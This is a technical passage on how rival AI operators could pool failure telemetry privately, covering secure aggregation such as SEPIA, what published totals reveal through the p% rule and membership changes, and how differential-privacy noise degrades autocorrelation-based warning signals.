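| Correlation between two named operators | Its count each minute | Products and sums | The correlation |
| Entropy of failures across tools | One count per tool | One product per tool, then a sum | The entropy and the overall total |
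| Number of different tools failing | 1 or 0 per tool | Four products per tool, then a sum | That number |

### SEPIA

The best-documented attempt to compute such statistics across separate networks is *SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2009), a software library from ETH Zurich. The networks that hold the data, called *input peers*, split their numbers into secret shares and send these to a usually smaller group of *privacy peers*, which compute and return the result. A network can take both roles. All the privacy peers must follow the protocol, and the data stay secret as long as fewer than half of them collude. Three privacy peers therefore protect against one curious peer, and nine protect against four.

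The team wanted SEPIA to keep up with live traffic by processing each five-minute window in no more than five minutes. Earlier designs tried to keep the number of communication rounds small, even though this required many more multiplications. SEPIA uses fewer multiplications and accepts more rounds. When thousands of operations run in parallel, they all wait for the network together, so the number of multiplications matters more than the number of rounds.

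Its test of whether two secrets are equal shows how much this saves. The privacy peers subtract one secret from the other and raise the difference to the power *p* − 1, where *p* is the prime modulus. By Fermat's little theorem, the result is 0 if the difference is 0 and 1 otherwise. With a modulus of 7, for instance, a difference of 3 gives 3⁶ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Comparing two internet addresses takes 34 multiplications, whereas an earlier method with fewer rounds needed 2,592.

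Burkhart and colleagues timed the software with 5 to 25 networks and 3 to 9 privacy peers. The last two columns below show results for nine privacy peers. A port is a numbered channel on which a program receives traffic.

| Task for each five-minute window | Longest running time | Data sent by each privacy peer, 25 networks | Estimated limit on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 21 traffic totals | Under 1.6 seconds | 141 kilobytes | Not estimated |
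| Adding traffic counts for 65,535 ports | Under 1.5 minutes | 4.7 megabytes | About 140 |
| Entropy of traffic across ports | Under 1.5 minutes | 8.5 megabytes | About 110 |
| Number of different source networks | Under 1.5 minutes | 50.5 megabytes | About 75 |

Finding security alerts that several networks had in common was slower because it required many comparisons, taking up to three and a half minutes with 30 alerts per network. Distance between machines slowed the computation less than the team had feared. Counting source networks with ten input peers and five privacy peers took 25 seconds on a local network and 37 seconds on machines around the world. It took 110 seconds when some of those machines had slower processors, because each round has to wait for the slowest machine.

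These times come from workstations with Pentium 4 processors. Even in a test on hardware of that era, five privacy peers performed about 83,000 multiplications a second. At that rate, the multiplications needed to compute the entropy of failures across 10,000 tools would take about an eighth of a second, so five operators do not need to restrict themselves to sums for the sake of speed.

### The Skype outage

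In August 2007, a Windows update caused many computers to restart. Those running the calling program Skype began to search for its *supernodes*, the better-connected machines that held its network together, and the resulting scanning lasted two days. Burkhart and colleagues had 11 days of traffic recordings, including the Skype outage, from the 17 largest customers of SWITCH, the Swiss research network. They ran SEPIA on these recordings to find out what the organisations could have learned from one another.

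Their simple detector used the first four days of traffic to learn the normal average and standard deviation for each organisation and for the total. It then flagged every five-minute window more than three standard deviations from the average. The team compared each organisation's flagged windows with those of the total. On average, 14.1% of the anomalous time was anomalous only in the organisation's own data, 20.3% in both, and 65.6% only in the total.

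Much of the time counted in the last figure may have involved trouble that never reached the organisation in question, so the figure doesn't measure missed warnings. Big organisations also weigh more in the total, so an alarm may reflect a big organisation's problem that a small one doesn't share. The clearest case is organisation 2, which had banned Skype and had no anomalies of its own, so the alarm from the total would have been false for it.

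*Enabling Collaborative Network Security with Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation* (Burkhart, 2011) lists six organisations whose own data showed the anomaly more than an hour after the total did, with delays of 1.2, 2.7, 3.6, 4.8, 15.5 and 23.4 hours. The organisation with the longest delay was among the worst affected and could have had almost a day to prepare. The other eleven would have had at most an hour's warning.

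More detailed statistics helped to explain the alarm. The anomaly at two organisations was 11.7 and 18.8 times the detection threshold, compared with an average of 2.6, so both could tell that they had a particular problem. Each turned out to be hosting a popular supernode. Burkhart also computed joint rankings of the busiest ports and outside addresses for the six largest customers. Several of the busiest outside addresses were the same everywhere, a strong sign of a single event, even though the affected ports differed from one organisation to the next.

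The replay detected an outage that was already under way. Some organisations could have had early notice because computers in different organisations installed the update and restarted at different times, so the first cases appeared in the total before the last organisations were hit. The team did not look for rising variance or autocorrelation before the outage, and the replay provides no evidence that a pooled series can predict a tipping point. In a pool of AI operators, the equivalent benefit would be that operators learn a fault is spreading through other platforms before it reaches their own. The pool would have to publish the number of affected operators along with the total, as Burkhart and colleagues recommend, so that a fault at one operator isn't mistaken for a widespread one.

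The replay also left the hardest practical question open, because all the traffic came from one provider that already held it. In 2011, Burkhart called the real benefits of collaboration the most interesting subject for future work. Burkhart also reported that an EU research project was using SEPIA and that another project planned to build it into an IBM traffic analyser.

### Later tests on real data

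Two later studies used real traffic to find out which problems several networks shared. *Federated Flow-Based Approach for Privacy Preserving Connectivity Tracking* (Djatmiko, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2013) used SEPIA to add up lists of internet destinations that each network's users couldn't reach. A destination that only one network can't reach suggests a local fault, while one that none of them can reach is probably down.

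They tested the idea on two recorded events. For Hurricane Sandy in 2012, they divided SWITCH's traffic into four artificial networks, and 51% to 57% of the outages visible in each also appeared in at least one other. After a fault at a large European exchange point in 2010, only 18.5% of the outages that six of SWITCH's customers saw were shared. They ran both case studies without the cryptography and tested the cryptography's speed separately.

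To turn lists into sums, each network uses the same formulas to assign every destination to several positions in a long row of counters. The privacy peers add up the rows, and each network looks up the destinations it is interested in. This took about two seconds or less. If the row is too short, too many destinations share the same counters. With 25 networks and 32,768 counters, 99% of the results were wrong, but with 262,144 counters almost none were.

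Comparing the lists entry by entry on secret shares would be exact but far too slow for a five-minute window, so Djatmiko and colleagues were right to prefer sums. For five networks with 2,114 destinations each, the roughly 45 million comparisons would take less than four hours at the 3,400 equality tests a second that Burkhart and colleagues measured. Djatmiko and colleagues' own estimate of at least 866 days is much too high because they multiplied the time for a single comparison by the number of comparisons, although SEPIA gets its speed from running thousands at once.

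*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a newer method that avoids most of these comparisons. It finds outside addresses that contacted at least three institutions within an hour, a good sign of an attack. Each institution turns every address in its log into a secret share of the number zero, using a curve that depends on the address and on a key that the collector doesn't have. Three institutions' shares of the same address lie on the same curve and combine to give zero, while shares of different addresses almost always give a random number. The collector can therefore find the matches without learning the addresses, and it tells each institution which of its own entries matched.

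The team tested this on a week of November 2023 logs from 54 Canadian institutions. On a server with 80 processor cores, matching an hour's logs took 170 seconds on average and 438 at most. In an average hour, 33 institutions took part, which meant checking 5,456 groups of three. Five operators pooling telemetry would form only ten such groups, so they could quickly find out which error messages had appeared on three or more platforms.

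These logs were also recordings, taken from a live programme in which 106 institutions send their traffic logs to CANARIE, Canada's research network, to look for this kind of match. Arpaci and colleagues report that the programme still collects the logs unencrypted.

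## What a published total reveals when operators are few

Secure aggregation hides each operator's count during the addition, but it does not limit what anyone can infer from the result. In an extreme case given by Burkhart and colleagues, five operators each secretly enter 1 if their platform is healthy and 0 if it isn't, and the protocol multiplies the entries. A product of 1 reveals that every platform is healthy. The participants therefore have to decide in advance whether the result is safe for all of them to know. For a total, that depends mainly on who is in the pool.

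### Subtraction and coalitions

A pool of two operators offers no protection, since each can subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. If the total for A, B and C is 850, A can subtract its own 400 and learn that B and C have 450 together. A can't split that figure without outside knowledge.

*Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar limit applies to groups of any size. No protocol can protect a participant from a coalition of all the others, though a smaller coalition learns only the sum of the remaining participants' counts. Firms' figures can be combined in this way without the firms agreeing to collude. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook for statistical offices, gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four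 firms behind a published total and can subtract their figures from it to find the fourth's. A company that sells monitoring software to several AI operators might be in the same position.

The sum of several unknown counts reveals a little about each of them. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this effect for average salaries, using as their model the Boston gender pay gap study, whose designers advised having at least five contributors. An attacker gains nothing by choosing its own entry strategically, since it can always subtract that entry from the total. The target is protected by the *spectators*, the participants who are neither attacker nor target. With *n* spectators whose figures follow the same bell curve as the target's, the total reveals ½ log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*) bits about the target, where one bit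 is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

When B tries to work out A's count in a pool of five, the other three operators are spectators, and the published total reduces B's uncertainty about A's count by about 0.21 bits. If B already knows A's average, its typical error in guessing A's count for a given minute falls from about 9 calls to just under 8. Baccarini and colleagues recommend at least five spectators, and so a pool of at least seven operators, to keep the loss below 5% of the original uncertainty, and 24 spectators to keep it below 1%. The percentages are only a rough guide because a loss of 0.21 bits is 7% of an original uncertainty of 3 bits and 4% of one of 5 bits.

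An outsider learns less than a participant because it has no count of its own to subtract. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026), which also analyses ordinary sums, puts the loss for each participant at 0.721 bits in a group of two, 0.163 in a group of five and 0.076 in a group of ten. The loss never reaches zero, and to reduce it further the group would have to change what it publishes, for example by adding random noise.

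### Unequal operators and the p% rule

These figures assume participants of similar size. sdcTools describes a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The regional total is therefore a close estimate of that company's turnover.

Statistical offices use the *p% rule* to catch such cases. They remove the two largest contributors from the total and compare what is left with the largest contribution. The total is unsafe if

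total − largest − second largest < *p*% of the largest.

The rule is built around the second-largest firm because that firm can best estimate a rival's figure. Subtracting its own contribution from the total gives it an upper limit for the largest firm's contribution, which is too high by exactly the amount the smaller firms contributed. An older rule looked only at the largest firm's share of the total, and sdcTools shows how it fails. If two firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000, neither dominates, yet the second can estimate the first's contribution to within 2%.

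Here is the test for four possible pools, using the operators' average counts and a *p* of 15:

| Pool | Total | Left without the two largest | 15% of the largest | Second-largest operator's estimate of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 700, or 75% too high | Safe |
| A, B, C | 850 | 150 | 60 | 550, or 37.5% too high | Safe |
| A, B, E | 750 | 50 | 60 | 450, or 12.5% too high | Unsafe |
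| C, D, E | 300 | 50 | 22.5 | 200, or 33% too high | Safe |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), a manual for researchers who work with its confidential data, gives the same formula and applies it to data from 1992 onwards. One sentence in the manual reverses the rule, but the formula is right. The Bureau also requires every figure to include data from at least three firms, which is the usual minimum according to sdcTools.

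A pool of rivals would find the rule harder to apply than a statistical office does. The office sees every firm's figure, while the operators would have to run the test on secret shares or ask an independent body to do it. The Bureau also never publishes its value of *p*, whereas operators that negotiated the rule among themselves would all know theirs. If B knew that the pool used 15, it could infer from the very publication of the five-operator total that A's count was at most 609, instead of 700.

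Prior knowledge is a bigger problem. If B can estimate the combined 300 of C, D and E to within 10%, it can work out A's count to within 30 calls, or 7.5%. A stricter version of the rule, which sdcTools calls the (*p*,*q*) rule, allows for this. With a *p* of 15, the five-operator total passes only if B's estimate of the smaller three could be off by 20% or more, and companies that watch one another closely may well estimate more accurately than that. If B, C and D collude, they can put A's count at no more than 450, again within 12.5%. They can't separate A's count from E's, as Zhang and colleagues' result implies, but E's is so small that this gives A little protection.

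Raising the minimum group size is a crude answer to these problems. sdcTools says there is little point in a general minimum above three, because nobody can tell how many participants will pool their knowledge. It advises counting companies under common ownership as one. The largest contributor can also agree to accept the risk. If A waived its protection, the pool of A, B and E would pass, because the test would then compare the remaining 50 with 15% of B's count, which is 45. Publishing the total might still breach competition law, which doesn't let the firms decide for themselves whether to accept the risk.

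A minimum of three operators per figure still lets the pool publish the overall total, but it restricts breakdowns. The pool would have to withhold the failure count for any tool that only one or two operators use. It would then have to withhold a second tool's count, because otherwise anyone could recover the first by subtracting the published counts from the total.

### When an operator leaves

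Suppose operator D drops out and the average total falls from 1,000 failed calls a minute to 900. Anyone who sees the totals can infer that D had about 100 failed calls a minute. An estimate based on a single minute before and after is typically off by about 27 calls, because both totals fluctuate. Averaging over an hour on each side cuts the error to about 6, even if half of every fluctuation carries over into the next minute. Averaging over a day on each side cuts it to about 1.

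Secure aggregation protects contributions within a single round, but a server can keep the totals from several rounds and subtract one from another. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So et al., 2021) describes this weakness in systems that train a model on many phones. Suppose operators A, B and C take turns being absent, and the three totals are 450, 550 and 700. These add up to 1,700, which counts each operator twice, so the combined count is 850. Subtracting each total from 850 gives the count of the operator that was absent. When the server picks participants at random, it can recover every contribution after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of participants. The paper's result is for the worst case, in which contributions don't change between rounds. Long-run averages of failure counts come fairly close to that.

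The U.S. Census Bureau calls the difference between a group and part of that group an *implicit sample*, and applies its usual tests to it. D's departure creates an implicit sample of one firm, which fails. No departure from a pool of five can pass, because either the operators who left or those who stayed will number fewer than three. A single newcomer also creates an implicit sample of one.

The remedy proposed by So and colleagues is to let participants join and leave only in fixed batches. Batches of two can be enough to protect against a curious server, but not against rivals. If D and E always joined and left together, the totals would reveal their combined 150, and D could subtract its own 100 to get E's 50.

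A pool of five operators would therefore need a fixed membership and would have to withhold the total whenever a member's count is missing. If each operator independently missed 1% of minutes, the pool would lose about 5% of its totals, often during outages, when they are most useful. To lose fewer, each operator could deposit secret shares of a typical count in advance, which the others would add in when that operator is missing. The total would then stay near 1,000 during D's outage, though part of it would be out of date. A permanent departure would still show once the others stopped adding the substitute count.

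A public event can also reveal one operator's figure, as a change of membership can. If A announces an hour of maintenance and truthfully enters zeros, the total drops by 400, and everyone can tell that A had been contributing 400.

### Market share

Rival operators can use the overall total to estimate their own market shares. Operator A divides its 400 failures by the total of 1,000 and learns that it has 40% of the failures, which is also its share of activity if agents fail equally often everywhere. If 0.8% of A's calls fail and 1% of everyone else's do, A's true share is 45%. But A knows its own failure rate and may have a fair idea of the industry's, which would let it correct the estimate. Burkhart and colleagues considered the total harmless because it describes all the networks together, which was reasonable for the universities and public bodies on a Swiss research network.

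Changes in the total may be more commercially valuable than the share. Suppose A cuts its price and its count rises from 400 to 440. If failure rates are steady, a total that stays at 1,000 means A took the extra traffic from its rivals, while a rise to 1,040 means the traffic is new.

In the three-bank example from Abbe and colleagues, each bank could use the total to calculate its own share of the real-estate loans and the combined loans of the other two. Abbe and colleagues themselves list market share among the data that financial firms treat as highly confidential, so their claim that the measures cannot be "reverse-engineered" to learn about individual firms is too strong. Adding more members makes it harder to isolate one rival's loans by subtraction, but every member still learns its own share.

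### Publishing less than the total

Operators can hide market share by publishing rates instead of volumes. Each could enter the percentage of its calls that failed, and the pool would publish only the average of the five percentages. If the normal rate is 1% everywhere, a fault that gives each operator 12 extra failures raises the average to 1.10%. This is a rise of 2.4 standard deviations, compared with three for the total, because E's erratic rate now counts as much as A's. A rate can also miss a surge, since it stays at 1% if calls and failures both double. And each operator still learns whether its agents fail more or less often than its rivals' do. The U.S. Census Bureau applies the p% rule to ratios too, so researchers who want to publish payroll per employee must test payroll and employment separately.

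The pool could also round its totals. The Bureau rounds counts between 1,000 and 9,999 to the nearest 100. If the pool rounded every total that way, D's departure would still show as a fall from 1,000 to 900, but a single pair of totals would only place D's count between 1 and 199. This protection weakens over time, because how often totals round up or down gradually reveals the true average.

A rounded total would still give some warning. In normal times, it would be 1,000 in all but about one minute in 80. A fault that added 60 failures would raise it to 1,100 about two-thirds of the time, and if the variance tripled, it would differ from 1,000 in one minute out of seven. Slower recovery would be much harder to measure, because autocorrelation is hard to estimate from a series that rarely changes.

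The operators could also subtract their own long-run averages before entering their counts. The published sum would then stay near zero, so its level would reveal neither the size of the market nor D's departure. Variance and autocorrelation would be unaffected, since both depend only on deviations from the average. If the operators mainly need those two statistics, this seems the easiest remedy. Changes in market share would still show until the operators updated their averages, and each update would erase part of any slow drift in failures.

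The most restrictive choice is to publish only whether the result crossed a threshold. Burkhart and colleagues' protocol for security alerts reveals an alert only if enough networks have reported it and its combined weight is high enough, because a network may not want to expose a problem that it alone has. The pool could similarly announce only whether the sum of the five deviations was above 60. An alarm that normally goes off in one minute out of 740 reveals about 0.015 bits a minute on all five operators combined. The comparison has to run on secret shares, but Burkhart and colleagues' software could do 86 such comparisons a second, and the pool would need only one or two a minute.

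The drawback is that nobody would have a pooled series to study. The operators would have to choose their statistics and thresholds in advance, with little record of past failures to guide them, and would have to compute any variance or autocorrelation while the totals were still secret.

A dishonest participant could also probe the threshold with false entries. In Burkhart and colleagues' system, a participant might report the same alert several times to find out whether anyone else had seen it. The software can therefore check for duplicate and oversized entries. In the pool, B could add 50 to its deviation so that the alarm went off whenever the true sum was above 10. B would learn a little about its rivals' current state, but the alarm would go off in about three normal minutes out of ten, and the other operators would soon want an explanation.

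## Differential privacy and its cost to the warning signal

Rounding a total or publishing only an alarm hides detail, but how much depends on what the reader already knows. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one firm's data can change the distribution of published results, and the limit holds whatever else the reader knows. The usual way to achieve it is to add random noise. In a telemetry pool, this noise can barely affect the warning signal or hide it completely, depending mainly on whose data the pool protects and for how long.

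### The definition and the noise

Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, compare two *neighbouring datasets*, which differ in the data of one individual. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

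With an ε (epsilon) of 1, no result can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely with a user's data as without them. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that a certain user had failed calls this hour can become at most 73% sure from the published results. The limit is 52.5% with an ε of 0.1 and 99.995% with an ε of 10. Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, though many deployed systems have used values up to 20.

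Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, describe the most common recipe. The *sensitivity* of a statistic, written Δ, is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, gives ε-differential privacy if the curve's scale is

*b* = Δ/ε.

The height of this curve falls by a factor of e for every distance *b* from the centre. Suppose one dataset gives a total of 1,000 and its neighbour gives 1,005. With *b* = 5, the curves for the two noisy totals are centred 5 apart, so their heights differ by a factor of at most e at any point, which is the limit for ε = 1. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*, or about 7 here.

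Each further release of the same data weakens the privacy guarantee, and the ε values add up. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. Calculations on results that are already noisy do not increase ε.

### Protecting a user or a whole operator

Suppose the pool publishes a total for every minute of an hour, with a target ε of 1 for the whole hour. It needs a *contribution cap*, a limit on how much one protected user or firm may add to a statistic in a stated period. Without a cap, the sensitivity has no limit.

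With a cap of 5 failed calls per user per hour, one user can change the hour's 60 per-minute totals by at most 5 altogether. Suppose a user has two failures in one minute and three in another. With noise of scale 5, the user's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^(2/5) for the first total and e^(3/5) for the second, or e for both together. Each total can therefore be published with noise that has a standard deviation of only 7, about a third of the pooled series' normal standard deviation of 20.

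A cap of 5 failures per minute lets one user add up to 300 failures in an hour. This raises the scale of the noise to 300 and its standard deviation to 424, which is 21 times the normal fluctuation.

Both caps give *user-level* protection, which covers everything a user does in the period. *Event-level* protection covers only one event, such as a failed call, and needs noise with a standard deviation of just 1.4. Near and Darais illustrate its weakness with a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes a coffee stand sells in a month. Event-level protection hides whether the customer bought one latte more or fewer, but not that they bought hundreds.

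*Operator-level* protection hides a firm's figures. The definition of differential privacy works as well for a firm as for a person, and the final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) refer to privacy loss to "entities" where the draft referred to individuals. Hiding operator A's whole count of 400 for a single minute requires noise with a standard deviation of 566. This assumes A never enters more than 400, so A would have to reduce its count to 400 in about half of all minutes. Hiding A's counts for the whole hour requires a sensitivity of 24,000 and noise with a standard deviation of about 34,000.

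The noise can be smaller if the operators submit deviations from their own long-run averages, which the pool might use to hide market shares. If A's deviation is limited to between −30 and 30, changing it can move the sum by at most 60, and the noise for one minute falls from 566 to 85. That is still more than four times the normal fluctuation, and the limit would cut off most of the deviation caused by a retry storm.

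The small noise of 7 also depends on two assumptions that a pool of AI operators may not meet:

- Each user must belong to only one operator. Someone with accounts on all five could add 5 failures on each, or 25 in total, and the noise would have to rise to 35. The operators can't easily enforce a joint cap without matching their customer lists, which is the kind of disclosure they want to avoid. They could each cap users at 1 instead, but would then discard many more failures.
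- The protection lasts for one hour. If the cap resets every hour, a user who has failures all day faces a combined ε of up to 24, which is practically no guarantee. To keep ε at 1 for the whole day with the same hourly cap, the pool would need noise of 170. Near and Darais warn that caps that reset periodically can be much weaker than a limit on a user's total contribution.

### What noise does to autocorrelation

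Write *s*² for the variance of the pooled series (400 in the running example), *n*² for the variance of the noise and ρ for the true lag-1 autocorrelation. Fresh noise every minute adds *n*² to the variance. It adds nothing on average to the covariance between one minute and the next, which stays at ρ*s*², because the noise in one minute has no connection with the noise or the signal in another. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

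measured autocorrelation = ρ × *s*²/(*s*² + *n*²).

*FLIP* (McElroy, Roy and Hore, 2022), a study of ways to protect official time series, derives the same reduction for autocorrelation over any delay. The table shows the reduction for a true autocorrelation of 0.8.

| What an ε of 1 protects | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of the noise | Measured autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed call | 1 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
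| A user for an hour, capped at 5 per hour | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| The same user with accounts on all five operators | 25 | 35 | 0.19 |
| A user for an hour, capped at 5 per minute | 300 | 424 | 0.002 |
| Operator A for one minute | 400 | 566 | 0.001 |
| Operator A for an hour | 24,000 | 33,941 | Practically 0 |

A constant reduction in the measured autocorrelation would not matter much, since the warning comes from a change in it. When disturbances take twice as long to fade, the true autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.71 and the variance doubles to 800. With noise of 7, the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.44 to 0.67, as large a rise as without noise. With noise of 424, it rises from 0.001 to 0.003.

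Noise has a similar effect on the detection of sudden faults. Without noise, an alarm set at 60 failures a minute above average goes off by chance in one normal minute out of 740. Noise of 7 raises that to about one in 400. With noise of 424, the pool would have to average seven and a half hours of totals before 60 extra failures a minute stood out by three standard deviations.

The operators can correct for the added noise because they know its variance, *n*², exactly. They subtract *n*² from the measured variance and divide the covariance by what is left. Ordinary measurement error is harder to correct for because its variance is usually unknown. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) proves that, in pairs of consecutive measurements, a slower system with more noise looks identical to a faster one with less.

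The correction removes the bias but not the uncertainty. If successive totals are independent, the variance of 400 can be estimated from an hour of them with a typical error of about 74. Noise of 7 raises that error to about 84, and noise of 424 raises it to about 52,000. At the higher noise level, the pool would need more than four years of totals to detect a tripling of the variance reliably. The corrected autocorrelation would also be useless, with a typical error of about 58 for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

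Longer windows also delay the warning. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) advises choosing a window long enough to show how the system behaves, but short enough to leave a series of estimates that can show a trend.

### Other kinds of noise

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, can do better when a user makes many small contributions. Its scale depends on the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, which for 5 failures in each of 60 minutes is 39 instead of 300. In exchange, the privacy guarantee becomes slightly weaker and gains a second parameter, δ. With δ at one in 100,000 and ε at 1, the noise falls from 424 to about 190. A true autocorrelation of 0.8 would then be measured as 0.009, which is better but still useless. For the cap of 5 per hour, Gaussian noise would be worse than Laplace noise, at about 25 instead of 7, because a user could have all five failures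 in the same minute.

The noise could also have the same autocorrelation as the original series, an approach Wang and Xu proposed in 2017, according to *Nonparametric spectral density estimation using interactive mechanisms under local differential privacy* (2025). This preserves a normal autocorrelation of 0.5 but doesn't help detect a warning signal. If the true value rose to 0.71, noise of 424 with an autocorrelation of 0.5 would keep the measured value at 0.501.

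McElroy and his co-authors avoid adding noise. Their *all-pass filter* shifts the fast and slow waves that make up a series by different random amounts of time, which leaves the variance and every autocorrelation unchanged. *Achieving Privacy Utility Balance for Multivariate Time Series Data* (Hore, McElroy and Roy, 2024) extends the method to several series at once and tests it on US workforce statistics. The method limits how much the published series improves an attacker's best linear estimate of the true one, which is a different guarantee from differential privacy. The general filter also mixes later values with earlier ones, which is fine for quarterly statistics but would delay a live warning.

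### Customers with thousands of agents

A cap protects users by discarding data, sometimes including data needed for a warning. Suppose one business customer runs 3,000 agents on A's platform, and a fault causes a total of 60 extra failed calls a minute for an hour. Under a cap of 5 per customer per hour, A passes on 5 failures and drops the other 3,595. If the failures had come from 3,600 different people, the cap would have dropped none of them.

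Caps also distort the timing. In a retry storm, each affected user reaches the cap after five failures and then disappears from the count, so the total rises for a few minutes and falls back as if the system had recovered. When the caps reset on the hour, the count jumps again, creating an artificial hourly cycle that affects both variance and autocorrelation. Near and Darais mention keeping a random selection of a user's events instead of the earliest ones. This would spread the losses over the hour, but the pool would have to wait until the hour ended to select the events.

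A higher cap requires more noise. Capping each customer at 500 failures per hour would require a standard deviation of 707. A cap on each agent instead of each customer keeps the noise low, but the ε values of one customer's 3,000 agents add up to 3,000. That might be acceptable for a company if its contract allows it, since a company's failed calls are often not personal data, but it would not be for a person who runs many agents.

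The operators could also count affected users instead of failed calls. They would count each user at most once an hour, at the first failure, so the noise would be only 1.4. This count would clearly show a fault that reached many customers, but not a storm among the agents of a few large ones. That seems a serious gap for agent populations, because one customer's agents may be numerous enough to destabilise a shared tool.

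### Splitting the noise among the operators

Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so it matters who adds it. *DisAgg* distinguishes three arrangements. In the *central* model, a trusted server sums the true counts and adds noise once. In the *local* model, every participant adds enough noise to protect its own data before sending anything. With the cap of 5 per hour, five operators would each add noise of 7, and the total would carry noise of about 16. In the *distributed* model, each operator adds only part of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that nobody sees anything but the sum.

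The distributed model works because the variances of independent noises add up. Noise with a standard deviation of about 7 has a variance of 50, so each of the five operators adds noise with a variance of 10. If the total noise is Gaussian, each part is also Gaussian. Laplace noise can also be split, and *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* (2026) adapts an earlier method for doing so. Masks already make every message look random, so each operator can add its share of the noise to its count before masking, without sending extra messages.

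*Distributed HDMM* points out that a single part gives too little protection by itself. The formal guarantee in *Counting on Dummies* (2026) likewise covers only the released totals, so the operators still need secure aggregation to hide what each one sends.

Colluding operators can subtract their own noise. If D and E do this, only three-fifths of the variance remains. To allow for two colluders, each operator has to add a third of the required variance instead of a fifth, which raises the total noise from 7 to about 9. To allow for four, each has to add the full required variance, and the distributed model loses its advantage over the local one. The extra noise also compensates for an operator that secretly adds none. *Giskard* (2026), a system for training models across many parties, uses this approach by replacing invalid noise contributions with zero and relying on the honest parties'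 noise.

Noise also affects the modular arithmetic. The parts have to be whole numbers, and large noise can push a total below zero. With noise of 424, an average total of 1,000 would fall below zero about once every 56 minutes. Modulo 10,000, a total of −50 becomes 9,950, which looks like a catastrophe. The pool therefore needs a larger modulus, with the upper half reserved for negative numbers.

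### Series that run for months

Telemetry is continuous, and errors accumulate when the pool adds up many noisy minutes. Suppose each user's contribution is capped at 5 failures per year, so that adding noise of 7 to each minute's count protects the user for the whole year. The total for all 525,600 minutes would then have an error of about 5,100.

*Continual release* methods, which date from 2010, keep a running total with much less error. The best known is the binary tree mechanism, which *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) describes as combining noisy counts of carefully chosen subsets. Over an eight-minute period, the software counts failures in each minute, each successive pair of minutes, each block of four and the full eight, and adds noise once to each count. The running total after seven minutes is then the sum of three noisy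 counts (minutes 1 to 4, minutes 5 and 6, and minute 7) instead of seven.

Counting by the minute for a year requires 20 block sizes. Every failed call falls into one block of each size, so each block needs 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 141. But no running total uses more than 19 blocks, so the standard deviation of its error never exceeds about 620. *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (2025) covers streams whose length isn't known in advance, as is usual for telemetry.

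The error cannot be made to grow much more slowly. For *n* time steps, *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) gives the tree's largest error as roughly (log *n*)² with Laplace noise and (log *n*)^1.5 with Gaussian noise. According to the paper, Bairaktari and Larsen proved in 2026 that no method's error can grow more slowly than (log *n*)^1.5, so the tree with Gaussian noise already achieves the slowest possible growth for suitably small δ.

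The tree helps a pool detect slow drifts in the number of failures over weeks or months. For periods shorter than a few days, adding up the ordinary noisy minute-by-minute counts is more accurate. The tree also makes autocorrelation harder to measure, because its single-minute counts have noise of 141 instead of 7.

### Publishing less to reduce the noise

Statistics with a narrower range have lower sensitivity. For example, the pool could publish only whether each total is above or below average, as +1 or −1. A change in A's count can then move the result by at most 2, so hiding that count requires noise of 2.8. The ratio of noise to signal is about 3 to 1, compared with 28 to 1 for the full total.

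*On the privacy cost for dependent Gaussian data* (2026) uses a formula that lets the operators recover the data's correlation, ρ, from such signs. If the data follow a bell curve, the correlation between two signs is (2/π) × arcsin ρ. A true autocorrelation of 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.59 between the signs, which falls to 0.066 after the noise is added. The operators would need about 35 hours of data to distinguish this from zero, compared with 17 years using the full totals with noise of 566. The protection still covers only one minute of A's data.

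The pool could protect A for a whole hour by publishing a noisy average of autocorrelations that each operator calculates for itself. *Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression* (2026) takes this approach with people, averaging estimates calculated separately from each person's data. If the operators limit their values to between 0 and 1, any one of them can change an average of five by at most 0.2, and the noise is 0.28, which is larger than the rise of 0.21 that the pool is meant to detect. The main obstacle to operator-level protection here is the pool's small size, since with 50 operators the noise would be only 0.028. The average would miss disturbances that spread between operators, but it would show a general slowing of recovery.

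The pool could also publish only an alarm. Xie and Zhang adapted a standard test called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The test gives each new observation a score, which is positive if the observation fits the start of a fault better than normal operation, and negative otherwise. It keeps a running sum of the scores, resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

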